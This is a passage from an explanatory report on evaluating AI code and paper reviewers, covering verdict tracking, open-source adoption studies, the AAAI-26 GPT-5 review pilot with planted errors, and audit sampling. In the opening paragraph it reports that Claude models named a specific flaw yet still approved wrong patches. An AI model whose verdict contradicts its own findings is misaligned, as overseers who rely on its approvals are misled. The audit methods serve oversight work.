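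Verdicts need to be tracked separately from the concerns a reviewer raises, because a reviewer can describe a problem and still approve the change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested Claude models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway, while in 106 it passed the patch without raising any concern. In the first group, the model might have judged that the task did not require the behavior in question. A team that records only verdicts can't distinguish these failures, although a stricter approval rule could help with the first kind but not the second.

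### AI comments in open-source projects

Independent researchers can't see a company's internal data, but they can see the review discussions and later code of public projects on GitHub. Three large studies used these records.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined review tools that projects had added to their automated workflows. They compared 4,486 AI comments with 1,166 human ones from the same 51 projects, and used language models to judge whether later changes addressed at least one point in each comment. The models' judgments were correct for about 92% of 150 hand-labeled comments.

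*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covered 300 projects up to November 2025. It counted a code suggestion as adopted only if the code's author edited the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived in the merged version. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used a much looser measure on 54,713 comments in Python projects, checking whether somebody had marked the discussion as resolved.

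| Study | What counted as success | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change dealt with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code adopted the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | Not measured |

The last row differs greatly from the other two at least partly because the definitions differ. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are different outcomes. Company studies have the same problem. The same paper cites a 73.8% resolution rate for automated comments at the manufacturer Beko, while *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter,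 which checks code against written best practices. These figures can't be used to rank the tools. The 54.8% for Codex also doesn't confirm OpenAI's 52.7%, because one counts closed discussions and the other counts code changes.

Both studies that compared AI reviewers with humans found that authors acted on human comments far more often than on AI comments. Part of the difference in Sun and colleagues' study comes from old models and crude tools. The most popular tool wrote one comment per file, and 40.4% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. Zhong and colleagues studied newer agents and still found a gap of 40 percentage points. Authors may also feel more obliged to answer a colleague than a machine, so the gap may reflect the reviewer's influence as well as the correctness of the comments.

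#### Why developers did not act

Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that the author had not adopted but that someone had answered.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer said it was fixed, but no matching change exists | 11.2% |
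| The developer preferred another approach | 10.2% |
| Postponed or unclear | 9.5% |

Almost a quarter of these "failures" had identified a problem that the developer then fixed, so an adoption rate understates how often comments are useful. A resolution rate could overstate it. If the developers in the 11.2% had closed the discussion, their comments would have counted as successes even though no fix appears in the code.

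The 28.7% does not necessarily hold for all unadopted suggestions, because more than 85% of the discussions that an AI started ended with its first comment, and people may be more likely to answer a comment when it is wrong. Cynthia and colleagues' results have the same problem, since only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments (7%) received a reply. The researchers read 470 of the discussions with replies. Of these, 67 concerned incorrect suggestions, 112 concerned deliberate design decisions, and in 114 the developer had accepted the comment without closing the discussion.

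Scaling those 67 up to all the replies gives roughly 150 unresolved comments that a developer called incorrect, or about 0.3% of the 54,713. This leaves out any that developers called wrong and then closed, but it still shows how easily a rate based on complaints can fall below 1%. Anthropic's reviewer may well be more accurate than these agents, but its published rate is not strong evidence of that. Checking every finding, as curl's maintainers did with the reports from OSS-Scanner, gives a much better measure of accuracy.

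### The AAAI-26 pilot

A review of a research paper produces even fewer signals, because there is no merge or later bug fix to track. The AAAI-26 pilot's organizers therefore surveyed readers of the AI reviews and later tested the system on planted errors.

GPT-5 wrote all the reviews. The system gave it each paper both as a PDF and as converted text, because with the PDF alone it had misread equations and tables. It then examined the paper in five stages:

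1. Story: the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it.
2. Presentation: clarity and organization.
3. Evaluations: the experiments, comparisons and statistics.
4. Correctness: the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables.
5. Significance: how the work compares with earlier publications.

The model combined the results into a draft, checked it for unsupported claims and revised it. The organizers ran the five stages on 30% of the papers first and inspected the output before continuing. Afterwards a second model, o4-mini, flagged reviews that appeared to reveal an author's identity, use offensive language or lack a required section, and people inspected those reviews. o4-mini was not given the papers, so it could not check whether a review's statements about them were true.

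#### What readers reported

The survey received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. People rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. But they rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

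Respondents could be right that the AI reviews both found and made more technical errors, because a reviewer that comments on more equations has more chances to do either. But these impressions can't be converted into error rates, because participation was voluntary, respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and only 575 responses about AI reviews came from authors, who were best placed to recognize a false statement about their paper.

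Biswas and colleagues sorted 320 of the written comments by theme. The most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Others concerned nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and shallow knowledge of the field.

Invented references were rare. The organizers checked 1,356 citations from 100 randomly chosen reviews, first with an automated tool and then by hand for the ones it flagged as doubtful. They found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. They did not check whether the cited papers supported what the reviews said about them.

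#### The planted errors

For the test, a language model inserted 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one error in each copy. The table compares the full system with a single prompt.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
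| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system was clearly better, but it sometimes dropped an error it had already found. The significance stage alone detected 53.2% of the errors of that type, while the final reviews reported only 44.8%. A tester could check the intermediate results to see whether the search missed an error or the later editing removed it.

The number of serious errors the system missed is much less certain. Two people examined 35 of the planted errors, and both considered 22 of them worth reporting in a review. At that rate, about 290 of the 783 planted errors were minor or disputed. The system missed 283, so in theory its detection rate for serious errors could be anywhere from about 42% to 100%. The correctness result is probably the most reliable, because both people accepted six of the seven correctness errors they checked, compared with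 three of seven each for presentation and significance.

The test did not count false alarms, and experts did not check a random sample of the pilot's reviews for false statements. Checking a sample would have been little work compared with the 22,977 reviews, and it would have provided an estimate of how many contained false statements, which the survey could not.

### Auditing approvals and silence

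To learn how often a reviewer passes flawed work, a team has to examine work that nobody has complained about, and it can't count on other reviewers to do this by chance. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on others.

An audit could work like this:

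1. Save every review with its verdict, comments, log, code version, model version and instructions.
2. Draw random samples from the changes the reviewer approved and, separately, from those on which it stayed silent. Include changes that have caused no trouble.
3. Have a person review each change as it stood at the time, without seeing the AI review, its verdict or any later fixes.
4. Mix in changes with known flaws, so that the auditors don't expect everything to be clean and the team can measure how many flaws they catch.
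5. Compare the auditors' findings with the AI review. Settle doubtful findings with a test or a second person, and record whether the reviewer praised the flawed point, approved the change as a whole or said nothing.

The team should also check a random sample of comments, including those that developers marked "Addressed" and those that nobody answered. This is the only way to find wrong advice that developers followed.

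A team may want to audit a larger share of the riskier approvals, but it then has to weight each group's flaw rate by that group's share of all approvals. Suppose the reviewer approved 9,000 routine changes and 1,000 changes to payment code, and the team audits 150 of each. It finds one flawed routine change (0.7%) and six flawed payment changes (4%). The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 4%, or about 1%. Dividing the seven flaws by 300 would wrongly give 2.3%.

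#### How many items to check

If a share *p* of approvals are false, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of approvals are false endorsements, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that audits 300 approvals and finds no false endorsements can therefore rule out rates well above 1%, but not 1% itself. At that rate, a reviewer that approves 10,000 changes a month could still be approving 100 flawed ones.

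This assumes that the auditors notice every flaw. If they catch only half, as developers working alone did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the highest plausible rate doubles.

| Approvals audited, no flaw found | Highest plausible rate, perfect auditors | Highest plausible rate, auditors who catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

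The limits rise quickly once the audit finds a false endorsement. Even if the auditors make no mistakes, one false endorsement in 300 changes is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%, and three with a rate of up to about 2.6%. At half an hour per change, 300 audits take 150 hours, so few teams will be able to show that the rate is much below 1%. For code where a rate of 1% would be unacceptable, the audit can't justify removing the human reviewer.

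These percentages are shares of approvals, not of flaws. If 1% of changes have a flaw, a reviewer that approved everything would also have a false approval rate of 1%. To find out whether the reviewer is useful, the team also needs to measure its detection rate on flaws planted in copies of recent changes. These copies must stay out of the release branch.

#### Tracing defects back to the review

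When a bug turns up after a merge, the team can find the change that introduced it and read the AI review of that change.

| What the review contains | What went wrong | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or approval of the flawed point | False endorsement | Whether the reviewer checked anything before approving |
| No comment on it | Missed flaw | Whether it opened the relevant file |
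| "Not checked" or "unable to judge" | Nobody followed up | Who should have looked |
| A correct warning, but an overall approval | Verdict and comment disagree | The rule for approving |
| A correct warning that the author dismissed | Human decision | Whether the warning gave evidence |

Only the first two rows are failures to detect the flaw. In the others, a better model might not have helped.

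Traced bugs are useful for finding causes but poor for estimating error rates, because they include only the flaws that somebody noticed. Bugs also take time to appear, so if a team counts them by the month of the review, the most recent months tend to look best. The team can correct for this by giving every review the same amount of time, for example by counting only the bugs found within 90 days of each merge.

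#### Repeating the audit

The results apply only to the version of the reviewer that the team tested. A new model, new instructions, tools or settings can all change them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about worse responses to three changes in the company's products, while direct access to the model through the API was unaffected. A team that repeated its tests only when the model's name changed would have missed these changes.

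Random audits are too slow to catch such a decline. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in false approvals from 1% to 2%, a team would have to audit about 2,300 approvals from before the change and 2,300 from after it. Planted flaws are much more efficient because every item gives the reviewer a chance to fail. About 350 planted flaws per version are enough to notice a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 60%, and fewer are needed if both versions review the same flaws.

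A team can test the reviewer on planted flaws and clean copies after every change to it, and on a fixed schedule in case the vendor changes something without notice. It can spread the random audit over the year. If the detection rate drops or false alarms rise, the team can suspend the reviewer's right to approve changes until it has found the cause. It should also replace some of the planted flaws regularly, because people will otherwise adjust the reviewer's instructions until it finds those flaws and not others.
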